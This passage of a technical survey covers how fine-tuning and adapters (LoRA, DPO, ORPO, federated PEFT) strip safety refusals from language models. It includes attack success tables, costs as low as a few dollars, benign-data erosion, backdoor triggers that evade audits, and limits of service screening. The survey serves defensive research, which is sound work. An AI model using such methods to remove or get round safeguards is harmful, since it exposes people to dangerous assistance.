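# Safety Removal, Data Leakage and Model Theft through Fine-Tuning and Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Language Models

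## Fine-tuning, adapters and the three things at risk

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller dataset. A hospital might use its discharge notes, and a software firm might use its own code. The original model is called the base model, and the fine-tuned model should keep most of its general ability while doing better at the narrower task. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains only a small number of parameters, often less than 1% of the total, and freezes the rest. The trained parameters fit into a small file called an adapter, which anyone with the base model can load on top of it.

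Cheap customisation creates three security problems. Tuning can remove a model's refusals of harmful requests, the tuned model can leak its training data, and other people can copy the tuned model. All three stem from ordinary training.

### What alignment trains in, and what fine-tuning rewards

A language model that has only been pre-trained continues the text it is given, and it will continue a harmful request about as readily as a harmless one. Safety alignment trains it to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave as its developer intends. In the simplest version, developers collect harmful questions, pair each with a safe answer, and train the model to produce those answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback instead trains the model on people's judgements of which answers are better. Both methods store the refusal behaviour in the same weights as the model's other abilities.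 Developers may also add filters around the model, but these are separate software.

Fine-tuning then changes those weights again. Text reaches the model as tokens (words or pieces of words), and for a dataset $D$ of prompts $x$ and wanted answers $y$, the standard loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \sum_{t} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the trainable parameters and $y_t$ for the answer's $t$-th token. A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gave probability 0.1 adds about 2.3. Training nudges the parameters, step by step, in whatever direction lowers the total.

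The sum runs only over $D$. If $D$ holds only discharge notes, the loss has no term for harmful requests. Two sets of weights that fit the notes equally well have the same loss, even if one still refuses such requests and the other answers them. If $D$ contains harmful requests with compliant answers, the loss falls as the model stops refusing. The only reason refusals might survive is that training starts from aligned weights and may not move far from them.

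Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, using Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta. They aligned the unaligned version themselves so that they could keep measuring its loss on the alignment data. They then fine-tuned it to classify the sentiment of sentences, mixing in increasing shares of harmful examples. Loss on the alignment data rose with the share of harmful examples, but accuracy at classifying sentiment hardly changed, so a customer who checked only the task score would not notice the problem.

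Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) write in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that even impeccable initial alignment may not survive custom fine-tuning. Providers could repeat the alignment training after every fine-tuning job, but according to Huang and colleagues they do not usually consider this, because alignment datasets are large, the cost would recur with each request, and the extra training may undo some of the fine-tuning the customer paid for.

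### LoRA, (IA)³ and norm-layer tuning

The most widely used PEFT method is low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed at Microsoft. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large weight matrices. Full fine-tuning may change every entry of such a matrix. Hu and colleagues guessed that the change a new task requires has a much simpler structure than the matrix itself, and they restricted it accordingly. For a matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns,

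$$W' = W + AB^{\top}$$

where $A$ is $m \times k$, $B$ is $n \times k$, and the rank $k$ is far smaller than $m$ or $n$. $W$ stays frozen, and training touches only $A$ and $B$, which hold $k(m+n)$ numbers between them. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, LoRA trains 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 numbers in its place, or 0.78%.

One of the two thin matrices starts with random values and the other with zeros, so their product is zero and the model begins training exactly as the base model. The formula above omits a constant factor that scales the product. After training, the owner can keep the adapter as a separate file, or compute $W'$ once and store the merged model, which runs as fast as the original. An owner who still has the adapter can subtract the product from $W'$ to recover the base model.

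Adapters are easy to share because their files are small. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred tuned versions then take up about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

(IA)³ adds no matrices at all. Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, train vectors that rescale signals already flowing through the network. In each layer one vector multiplies the attention keys (which determine how strongly tokens attend to one another), another multiplies the values (the content they pass on), and a third multiplies the hidden activations of the feed-forward part:

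$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,(l_k \odot K^{\top})}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)(l_v \odot V), \qquad (l_{\mathit{ff}} \odot \gamma(W_1 x))\,W_2$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the attention queries, keys and values, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and $\gamma$ is the feed-forward part's activation function. Every entry of the three vectors starts at one, which leaves the model unchanged. Training then increases some signals and reduces others. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to PEFT methods, reports that about 0.02% of the parameters are trainable for T0-3B, a three-billion-parameter model.

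Norm-layer tuning is sparser still. Language models contain normalisation layers, which bring a vector of activations to a standard size and then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. In the variant common in current models,

$$\text{Norm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}} \odot g$$

with $d$ the number of coordinates, and the method trains only the gains $g$. Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning LayerNorm in Attention*, used it to teach text models to handle images. With everything else frozen they trained 0.004% of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model, and across five benchmarks the result beat LoRA by 4.3% on average.

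How well (IA)³ and norm-layer tuning learn seems to depend heavily on the task. Of the PEFT methods Liu and colleagues compared, only (IA)³ beat full fine-tuning on small datasets. In *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024) tuned four models on medical exam questions, and only LoRA improved all four. In their set-up, LoRA trained 40 million parameters of Llama-2-7B-Chat (0.59%), (IA)³ trained 0.6 million (0.009%) and norm-layer tuning trained 0.3 million (0.004%).

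Training a small share of a model's parameters can still change its behaviour substantially. In the same study, a few malicious participants training less than 1% of the parameters undid most of a model's refusals.

### One round of federated fine-tuning

Federated fine-tuning lets several data owners, such as hospitals, banks or the users of a phone keyboard, train a model together when they cannot or will not pool their data. Each participant, called a client, keeps its data locally, and a central server coordinates the training. The scheme goes back to work at Google for mobile devices, published by McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) as *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*.

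Every client already holds the frozen base model, so only the adapter has to travel. At the start of round $t$ the server sends the current adapter parameters $\theta_t$ to a selected group of clients $S_t$. Each client $k$ trains the adapter for a number of steps on its own data and sends back the difference $\Delta\theta_{k,t}$ between what it ended with and what it received. The server then takes an average, weighted by the number of training examples $m_k$ that each client has:

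$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{m_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} m_j}\, \Delta\theta_{k,t}$$

If three hospitals take part with 1,000, 1,000 and 8,000 records, their updates get weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The hospitals then receive the new adapter, and the next round begins.

The scheme is attractive because the server never sees the records, but this also makes it vulnerable. Plain averaging doesn't distinguish helpful updates from harmful ones, and the server can't inspect the data behind them. Keeping the records local also doesn't guarantee their secrecy, because updates can leak information about them. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that an update can never contain more information than the data that produced it, and will generally contain much less. But they also noted that in a simple model with one input per vocabulary word, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal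 exactly which words a user typed. The sum of many updates from a large network is harder to attack, though attacks remain possible.

### What is at risk, and who can reach it

The first thing at risk is the model's refusal of harmful requests. Losing it hurts the developer, whose safety work is undone, and anyone who is then harmed with the help of the model's answers.

The privacy of the tuning data concerns the people whose records are in it. An attacker may try to determine whether a given record was in the training data (membership inference) or to reconstruct the records from the updates that clients send (gradient inversion).

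The third thing at risk is ownership of the adaptation. A good adapter takes expensive data and much trial and error to produce, but it fits in a few megabytes. A rival can steal the file, or can query the tuned model and train an imitation on its answers (model extraction).

What an attacker can do to any of these depends on their access. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers who insert samples into training data, edit the weights, publish adapters, or reach the model only through a provider's fine-tuning interface. The table adapts these categories to the four settings relevant here, with a federated client as the attacker who supplies tainted data.

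| Setting | What the attacker sees | What the attacker controls | What the defender can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Every parameter | Data, loss, training procedure and the weights themselves | Nothing after release; protection has to be in the weights already |
| Fine-tuning service | The tuned model's answers | The uploaded data | Filter the data, change the training, test or repair the result |
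| Federated training | As a client, the base model and each round's shared adapter; as a dishonest server, the clients' updates | As a client, its own data and, under stronger assumptions, the update it sends | Screen or limit updates, repair the model after training |
| Shared adapter | The base model, if public, and the parameters of any adapter it downloads | As a publisher, everything in the adapter file | Inspect the adapter before loading it, test the combined model |

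Most research on fine-tuning services assumes the arrangement in the second row. In the threat model of Huang and colleagues, the customer chooses the data and the provider controls the algorithm and all its settings. OpenAI has since begun to withdraw this kind of service. According to its *Deprecations* page, it closed self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had not used it before, and its remaining active customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model.

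*One Year of Tinker* (2026), from Thinking Machines Lab, describes the company's Tinker service, in which customers write their own training loop and loss function and the company runs the hardware. These customers control nearly everything that the owner of a downloaded model does, so a defence that relies on the provider choosing the training algorithm cannot be applied. The extra risk to refusals is probably modest, since the models on offer are largely open-weight ones that an attacker could download and fine-tune elsewhere. But the service removes the need to find computing power, which is a real obstacle for its largest models, at a trillion parameters.

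### Measuring harm and usefulness

Researchers usually measure lost refusals by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully. Papers differ in how they decide which answers are harmful. Li, Ngai and colleagues had an OpenAI model judge each answer and warned that its verdicts are approximate. Huang and colleagues used a trained classifier and called the result a harmful score. ASRs from papers with different judges or test requests are not directly comparable.

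The crudest judge searches each answer for stock refusal phrases and counts any answer without one as a success. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with human ratings. Five labellers rated the harmfulness of each of 1,361 answers to jailbreaks (prompts reworded to get past a model's refusals). On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase-matching scores averaged 0.48 higher than the human ratings. Many answers contained neither a refusal nor usable information.

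Their alternative, StrongREJECT, consists of 313 harmful requests in six categories and a scoring rule for the answers:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A judging model sets "refused" to 1 or 0 and rates the answer's specificity and persuasiveness on five-point scales, which the formula converts to numbers between 0 and 1. Refusals and empty rambling both score 0. An answer rated 0.25 for specificity and 0.5 for persuasiveness scores 0.375, whereas phrase matching would have counted it as a full success. Averaged over the labelled answers, this score differed from the human rating by only 0.01. A yes-or-no classifier from another benchmark, HarmBench, did about as well on this measure, so the problem is counting non-refusals as successes, not ASR itself. With 313 requests, the average is accurate to within about 0.05 at 90% confidence,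 so smaller gaps between two models deserve little weight.

The formula reflects that a harmful answer requires both willingness and ability. To isolate ability, Souly and colleagues tested the jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose makers had trained away its safety behaviour. Dolphin already answered harmful requests, so any fall in its score had to come from worse answers. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in aligned models tended to lower Dolphin's scores most, and they also lowered GPT-4o's marks on ordinary exam questions. Jailbreaks change only the prompt, and changing a model's weights need not reduce its ability in the same way. In the sentiment experiment on Llama-2-7B, harmful tuning barely reduced task accuracy.

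That is why a safety figure needs a utility figure beside it, usually accuracy on a benchmark. An attack that removes refusals and leaves the model competent is much more worrying than one that leaves it incoherent, though a careless judge may give both the same ASR. Utility matters even more when testing defences, because a model that answers every question with gibberish has an ASR of zero. An aligned model also has an ASR near zero if the defence has blocked all learning, and it will pass tests of general ability too. That failure shows up only when the model's accuracy on the customer's own task is compared with what tuning achieves without the defence.

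## How training on harmful examples removes refusals

In the most direct form of harmful fine-tuning, the attacker collects a small set of harmful requests, pairs each with an answer that complies, and runs ordinary fine-tuning on the pairs. Making compliant answers more likely also reduces the probability of refusals, because an answer can't start by both complying and refusing.

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples is enough to make some models answer other kinds of harmful requests too. The model probably learned most of what it needs to answer them during pre-training. Safety alignment adds a general tendency to refuse many kinds of requests, so weakening that tendency affects all of them. Huang and colleagues found some evidence of this. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on harmful examples, the loss also fell on harmful examples held out of the training set. Fine-tuning on sentiment classification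 alone did not have this effect.

### The first demonstrations, in 2023

Four research groups published versions of the attack in October and November 2023. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the open-weight Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. They tested the models on 330 other harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the main rate they report is the share of answers graded 5.

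Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models from five organisations on 100 examples each. Their 200 test questions covered three categories absent from the training examples: illegal activity, hate speech and malware. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, asked whether a stronger model would be more resistant. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on 340 examples through OpenAI's service and tested it on 59 requests.

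In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used an adapter to tune a 70-billion-parameter model. Storing the frozen weights at reduced precision let them do this on a single GPU. They did not publish their training data or the tuned weights.

The last two columns of the table show the share of harmful test requests that each model answered, judged by each study's own standard.

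| Study | Model | Harmful examples | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10 | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 100 | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 | 6.8% | 94.9% |
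| Lermen and colleagues | Llama-2-70B-Chat | Undisclosed | 5.0% | 99.4% |

The standards for counting an answer differ widely. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals, mainly with the crude phrase search from the StrongREJECT comparison, and in the table every other response counts as an answer, however useless. A person also read every response on this benchmark to find refusals the search had missed. The GPT-4 figure comes from 56 of 59 requests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 98%. Yang and colleagues offer the best evidence that the answers were actually harmful. Their human raters put 76% of the tuned Llama-2-13B-Chat's answers in the worst of five grades and another 18% in the second worst.

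The other seven models behaved similarly. Before tuning, the eight models answered between 0% and 25.5% of the questions, and afterwards each answered at least 98%.

The effect also spread to languages and types of request that were absent from the training data. Yang and colleagues tuned Llama-2-13B-Chat only on English examples, yet it then answered 98.5% of the test questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French, up from about 19% in each. Lermen and colleagues included no copyright requests in their training data, but their model still answered most of the 103 in their test. The spread has limits, however. When Zhan and colleagues tried 16 more complex requests on their tuned GPT-4, it answered ten directly and the other six only after further manipulation in conversation. The original GPT-4 kept refusing those six under the same manipulation.

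All three groups that checked general ability found it nearly intact. Llama-2-13B-Chat's average score over six benchmarks fell from 55.8 to 55.1, while that of InternLM-7B, another of the eight models, rose from 46.2 to 48.8. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, GPT-4 fell from 82.0% to 81.3% and Llama-2-70B-Chat gained a point. A weaker model had written GPT-4's training answers. If GPT-4 had simply learned to imitate them, its general performance should have dropped towards the weaker model's level, but it stayed well above GPT-3.5's.

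The attacks were also cheap. Qi and colleagues paid OpenAI less than $0.20 for the run with ten examples. Zhan and colleagues put the full cost of their attack at under $245, most of it for writing the requests, and Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200. Meta had used around 100,000 examples to make Llama 2 safe. Because so few examples could undo that training, Qi and colleagues concluded that current alignment methods make relatively surface-level changes to a model.

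Costs soon fell further. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training of Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The change can be stored in an adapter of under 100 megabytes, so one person can train it and easily share it with anyone who has a copy of Llama 3.

### Which tuning methods misalign most

Each of the 2023 studies tuned a given model in only one way. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six tuning methods on four open-weight models of seven to nine billion parameters: Llama 3.1, GLM-4, Gemma 2 and Mistral. Four of the methods train the model to imitate example answers. They are LoRA, (IA)³ and two variants of LoRA: QLoRA, which compresses the frozen weights, and AdaLoRA, which gives a higher rank to the matrices that matter more.

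The other two are preference methods, which learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$: a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. Developers use them for alignment, with the safe answer preferred. An attacker swaps the two. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{P_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

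where $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before tuning, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) minimises

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log P_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where the odds of an answer are $P/(1-P)$ and $\lambda$ is a weight. The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and the second rewards the model for favouring one answer over the other.

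Zhang and colleagues trained on up to 390 harmful questions and tested on 1,900 others, with three judging models voting on each answer. ORPO misaligned the models most and was the only method that worked well on Gemma 2, the most resistant of the four models. (IA)³ had hardly any effect on any model. LoRA needed the least data. Thirteen examples, one for each category of harm, were enough to compromise every model except Gemma 2. However, LoRA lowered average benchmark accuracy by about six points, compared with one point for ORPO. The results for DPO are less clear, since the paper groups it with LoRA in one place and calls it largely ineffective in another.

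A difference between the two loss functions may explain why ORPO did better than DPO. DPO compares the two answers only with each other, so its loss falls when a refusal becomes less likely, even if the compliant answer becomes no more likely. The model can then unlearn its refusal without learning what to say instead. The first term of ORPO's loss directly favours the compliant answer. Zhang and colleagues looked for this difference in Gemma 2 by decoding its intermediate layers into words. In the original model, the later layers decoded to apologies, and LoRA left that pattern largely in place. After DPO they decoded to expressions of hesitation, and after ORPO to harmful content. They show this for a single prompt, so it illustrates the explanation more than it proves it.

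The ranking may not hold in other settings, because Zhang and colleagues ran each method in only one standard configuration. In the medical-exam experiments of Li, Ngai and colleagues, (IA)³ was also less reliable than LoRA at teaching an ordinary task. It may have failed to misalign models only because it taught them little of anything. If so, it would be a poor basis for a defence, because customers who want real customisation will choose a method that teaches the model more effectively.

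Zhang and colleagues also tried to repair the damage by training the models again on public safety data. On Llama 3.1, DPO produced the largest repairs, lowering the share of unsafe answers by 76 percentage points after ORPO or AdaLoRA had misaligned the model, though benchmark accuracy dropped by nine or ten points. But after misalignment with LoRA or QLoRA, DPO did not lower the share at all, and the best alternatives lowered it by only about 30 points. This matters because LoRA is the method an attacker is most likely to have used.

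Repair could even make a model less safe. Realigning Gemma 2 with ORPO raised its share of unsafe answers by 19 to 40 percentage points in cases where it had resisted the original attack. One possible reason is that the preferred answers in the safety data only have to be less harmful than the rejected ones, so training on the preferred answers could make an already cautious model less cautious. A service that receives a model of unknown history should therefore test it both before and after trying to repair it.

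### Removing refusals is different from teaching skills

A model's knowledge limits how dangerous it can be once it stops refusing. In a 2024 policy brief for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Qi and colleagues pointed out that their tuned model would help with malware and bomb-making, although they had never trained it on those tasks. They concluded that the tuning had removed the guardrails and exposed undesirable behaviour that was already there.

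An attacker with more money could also try to add dangerous skills. OpenAI studied this possibility before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who had strong technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not have built such a model from scratch. They trained the larger model, which has about 120 billion parameters, with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning tools. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes answers that earn a high reward more likely.

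They first removed the refusals by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusal rates fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. They then tried to improve its abilities in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on specialist questions and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competitions, in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden string of text.

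Wallace and colleagues used o3, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models, as the baseline. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which its internal rules require extra safeguards. In biology, a model rated High would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, so that refusals would not distort the comparison.

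Tuning substantially improved gpt-oss's performance in biology. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused them all, while the tuned model scored higher than human experts. The tuned model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after extra training on that task. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On another set of tests by SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, the two models scored about the same.

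Wallace and colleagues attribute most of that gain to the removal of refusals and to the browser. Cybersecurity tests measure skill more cleanly, because the released model had never refused them. After training on hacking challenges, the model scored slightly higher on professional-level problems, but the improvement was small enough to be chance, and the model stayed below o3. In simulated computer networks, where an attack takes a long chain of steps, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, which training on a few hundred hacking challenges did little to fix.

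OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even this training had not brought the model to the High level, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might get further with more training data or better software around the model. They tuned only gpt-oss, and similar tuning might have raised the scores of rival open-weight models. On most of the biology tests, at least one rival already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss.

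The study therefore supports the conclusion that in 2025 a well-funded team could remove almost all refusals from a strong open-weight model but could add little dangerous skill to it. This is reassuring only while the models lack that skill to begin with. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was already treating one of its closed products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, and it has since released several stronger generations of models. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open-weight models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace. Removing the refusals from such a model, at a cost of a few dollars, would be enough to make its dangerous skill available.

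### How fine-tuning services screen uploads and test results

A fine-tuning service can check its customers' work, whereas nobody can inspect what happens to a downloaded model. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists the usual measures: filtering the training data, testing the tuned model, and moderating its answers while people use it. These checks also protect honest customers. Huang and colleagues think most harmful examples reach a service by accident, in data that a customer could not or did not filter.

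In 2023, OpenAI's screening flagged none of the harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded. They also ran their 100 harmful examples through three public moderation tools. OpenAI's tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers, and the other two flagged between 4% and 27%. GPT-4 gave all 100 the highest harmfulness score when its prompt included the usage policy and a grading scheme. For openly harmful data, the weakness was therefore in the filters and could be fixed. OpenAI began to filter some harmful inputs after Zhan and colleagues reported their GPT-4 results, though the training examples Zhan and colleagues had used still passed when they wrote their paper.

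Later systems are stricter. Microsoft's Azure documentation, as of March 2025, describes two checks. The service scans the training data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity, telling the customer which categories caused the failure. After training, it tests the model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI likewise rejects files with too many examples that violate its policies, and states in *Safety checks* that it tests all fine-tuned models.

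Strict checks also stop legitimate work. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports that the service blocked a file in which the public moderation tool had flagged nothing. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer reports that a model trained to plan data analyses failed OpenAI's safety tests, as did a model tuned on an older dataset that had passed before. A reply mentions an update to stop this from happening again. These are single complaints, and neither OpenAI nor Microsoft gives error rates in these documents, so it's hard to judge how well either check works.

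Tests of the finished model can miss a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Qi and colleagues built one into GPT-3.5 Turbo to see whether an audit would detect it. The model gave answers rated most harmful to 4.2% of their ordinary test requests, close to the original model's 1.8%, but to 63.3% when the trigger was present. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) found in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* that data filters that check training examples one at a time are not enough either.

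The number of services to protect is changing too. On 2 July 2026, OpenAI withdrew further from self-serve fine-tuning by closing new jobs to organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The choice of models was already narrow, and one customer wrote in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that only versions of GPT-4.1 and the small reasoning model o4-mini could be tuned. Tessl, which makes tools for software developers, reported after OpenAI's announcement that business customers could still tune Gemini models through Google's Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker is another option.

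For the services that remain, better filters can stop the simplest version of the attack, in which the uploaded examples are visibly harmful. They protect much less well when a customer's data contains nothing harmful, because Qi and colleagues observed that training on such data can also weaken the model's refusals.

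## Why harmless training data can also weaken safety

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two harmless public collections of everyday instructions with answers. Both models then gave more harmful answers than before, though the increase was smaller than after tuning on harmful examples.

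Some harmless datasets weaken a model's refusals much more than others. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses to explain how to rob a bank. After LoRA training on 1,600 Alpaca examples it offers a plan, but after the same amount of training on school maths problems it still refuses. The paper tested 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models and found weakened refusal in 84, meaning that they answered at least 10 percentage points more of the harmful test requests than the original model did. In the main LoRA experiments, with 21 runs per dataset, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21, Dolly in 18 and a set of coding instructions in 15. Maths problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect on refusal, but the maths problems raised the rate of harmful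 answers by 23 to 35 percentage points in one model, OLMo-2-13B.

### How much refusal ordinary data removes

Three other studies tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless data: *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), and *Accidental Vulnerability* (Pandey, Simko and colleagues, for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI). The last two columns of the table show the share of harmful requests that the model answered on each study's own test.

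| Study | Tuning | Harmless data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Full | 100 Alpaca examples | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | LoRA | 100 Alpaca examples | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | LoRA | 5,000 Alpaca examples | 6.2% | 44.8% |
| Cao and colleagues | LoRA | 1,600 general or coding instructions | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% |
| Cao and colleagues | LoRA | 1,600 maths or medical questions | 0.7% | 0.3–1.4% |
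| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | LoRA | 7,473 maths problems | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| Pandey and colleagues | LoRA | Alpaca | 18.8% | 20.4% |

Even for one model, the effect ranges from nothing to the loss of most refusals. The highest figure comes from training that also damaged the model's general ability, lowering its MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%. The small effect that Pandey and colleagues found may reflect light training, because they stopped each run once the training loss reached a fixed value. Their starting figure was high because they tested with automated jailbreaks.

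Random variation makes these comparisons harder. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, using 150 saved versions of two small open-weight models. They repeated every fine-tuning run five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. Tuning on Alpaca or Dolly raised the harmfulness score substantially in every case. But after four passes through Dolly, Llama-3.2-1B could score 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. A difference of 0.09 between two defences could therefore be due to chance if each was tested with a single run. Sampling answers with more randomness also raised the Llama scores on average, but not the Mistral scores.

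Fraser and colleagues found one exception to the rise. GPT-4o-mini's harmfulness score fell after they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards during or after training, so the result is weak evidence of what fine-tuning alone would have done.

A later study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, from the same Canadian research council, found that the choice of test can reverse the conclusion. After training on maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. Judging models also made mistakes. Qwen3-4B, tuned on multiple-choice science questions, learned to reply with a single letter even to harmful requests, and the judge, Llama Guard, rated many of those letters unsafe. The version with the best science score had a harmfulness rate of 48.7%, up from 27.0%, but much of that increase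 may be due to the judge's mistakes.

### What the damaging data has in common

Pandey and colleagues looked for features of a dataset that predict the loss of safety. They compared Alpaca, three specialist datasets (law, engineering and cybersecurity) and two openly harmful ones. Jailbreaks succeeded more often after training on datasets with longer and more toxic answers, with rank correlations of about 0.7, and less often when the answers had a more varied vocabulary, with a correlation of −0.71.

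These correlations are weak evidence about harmless data. The harmless sets raised the average success rate by only 1.2 to 2.9 points, while the harmful ones raised it by 23.7 and 42.9 points, so any feature that separates harmful sets from harmless ones will correlate strongly with the outcome. The reported percentages are also consistent with a test of 80 requests per jailbreak method. If that was the test size, each harmless set added zero to four successes per method, too few to rank the harmless sets against each other.

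Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones written by Llama-3.2-1B, the model they were about to tune. Training on its own answers weakened the model's safety far less than training on the original answers, and one pass through the rewritten Dolly set even made it slightly safer. Fine-tuning alone is therefore not enough to remove refusals; the model has to learn something new. This is consistent with how the loss function works, because an answer the model would probably have written anyway adds little to the loss and so changes the weights little.

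But training on new content does not explain why refusals would weaken more than other abilities. Researchers have offered several explanations, some about the model and others about the data.

### Shallow refusals and safety-critical weights

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey rival explanations in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. One proposal is that alignment mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A language model generates each token based on the ones before it, so an answer that opens with an apology will probably continue as a refusal, and one that opens with the first item of a list will probably continue with more items. Ordinary instruction data contains thousands of answers that start helping immediately. Training on them could make helpful openings more likely even after harmful requests, and the rest of the answer would continue in the same way.

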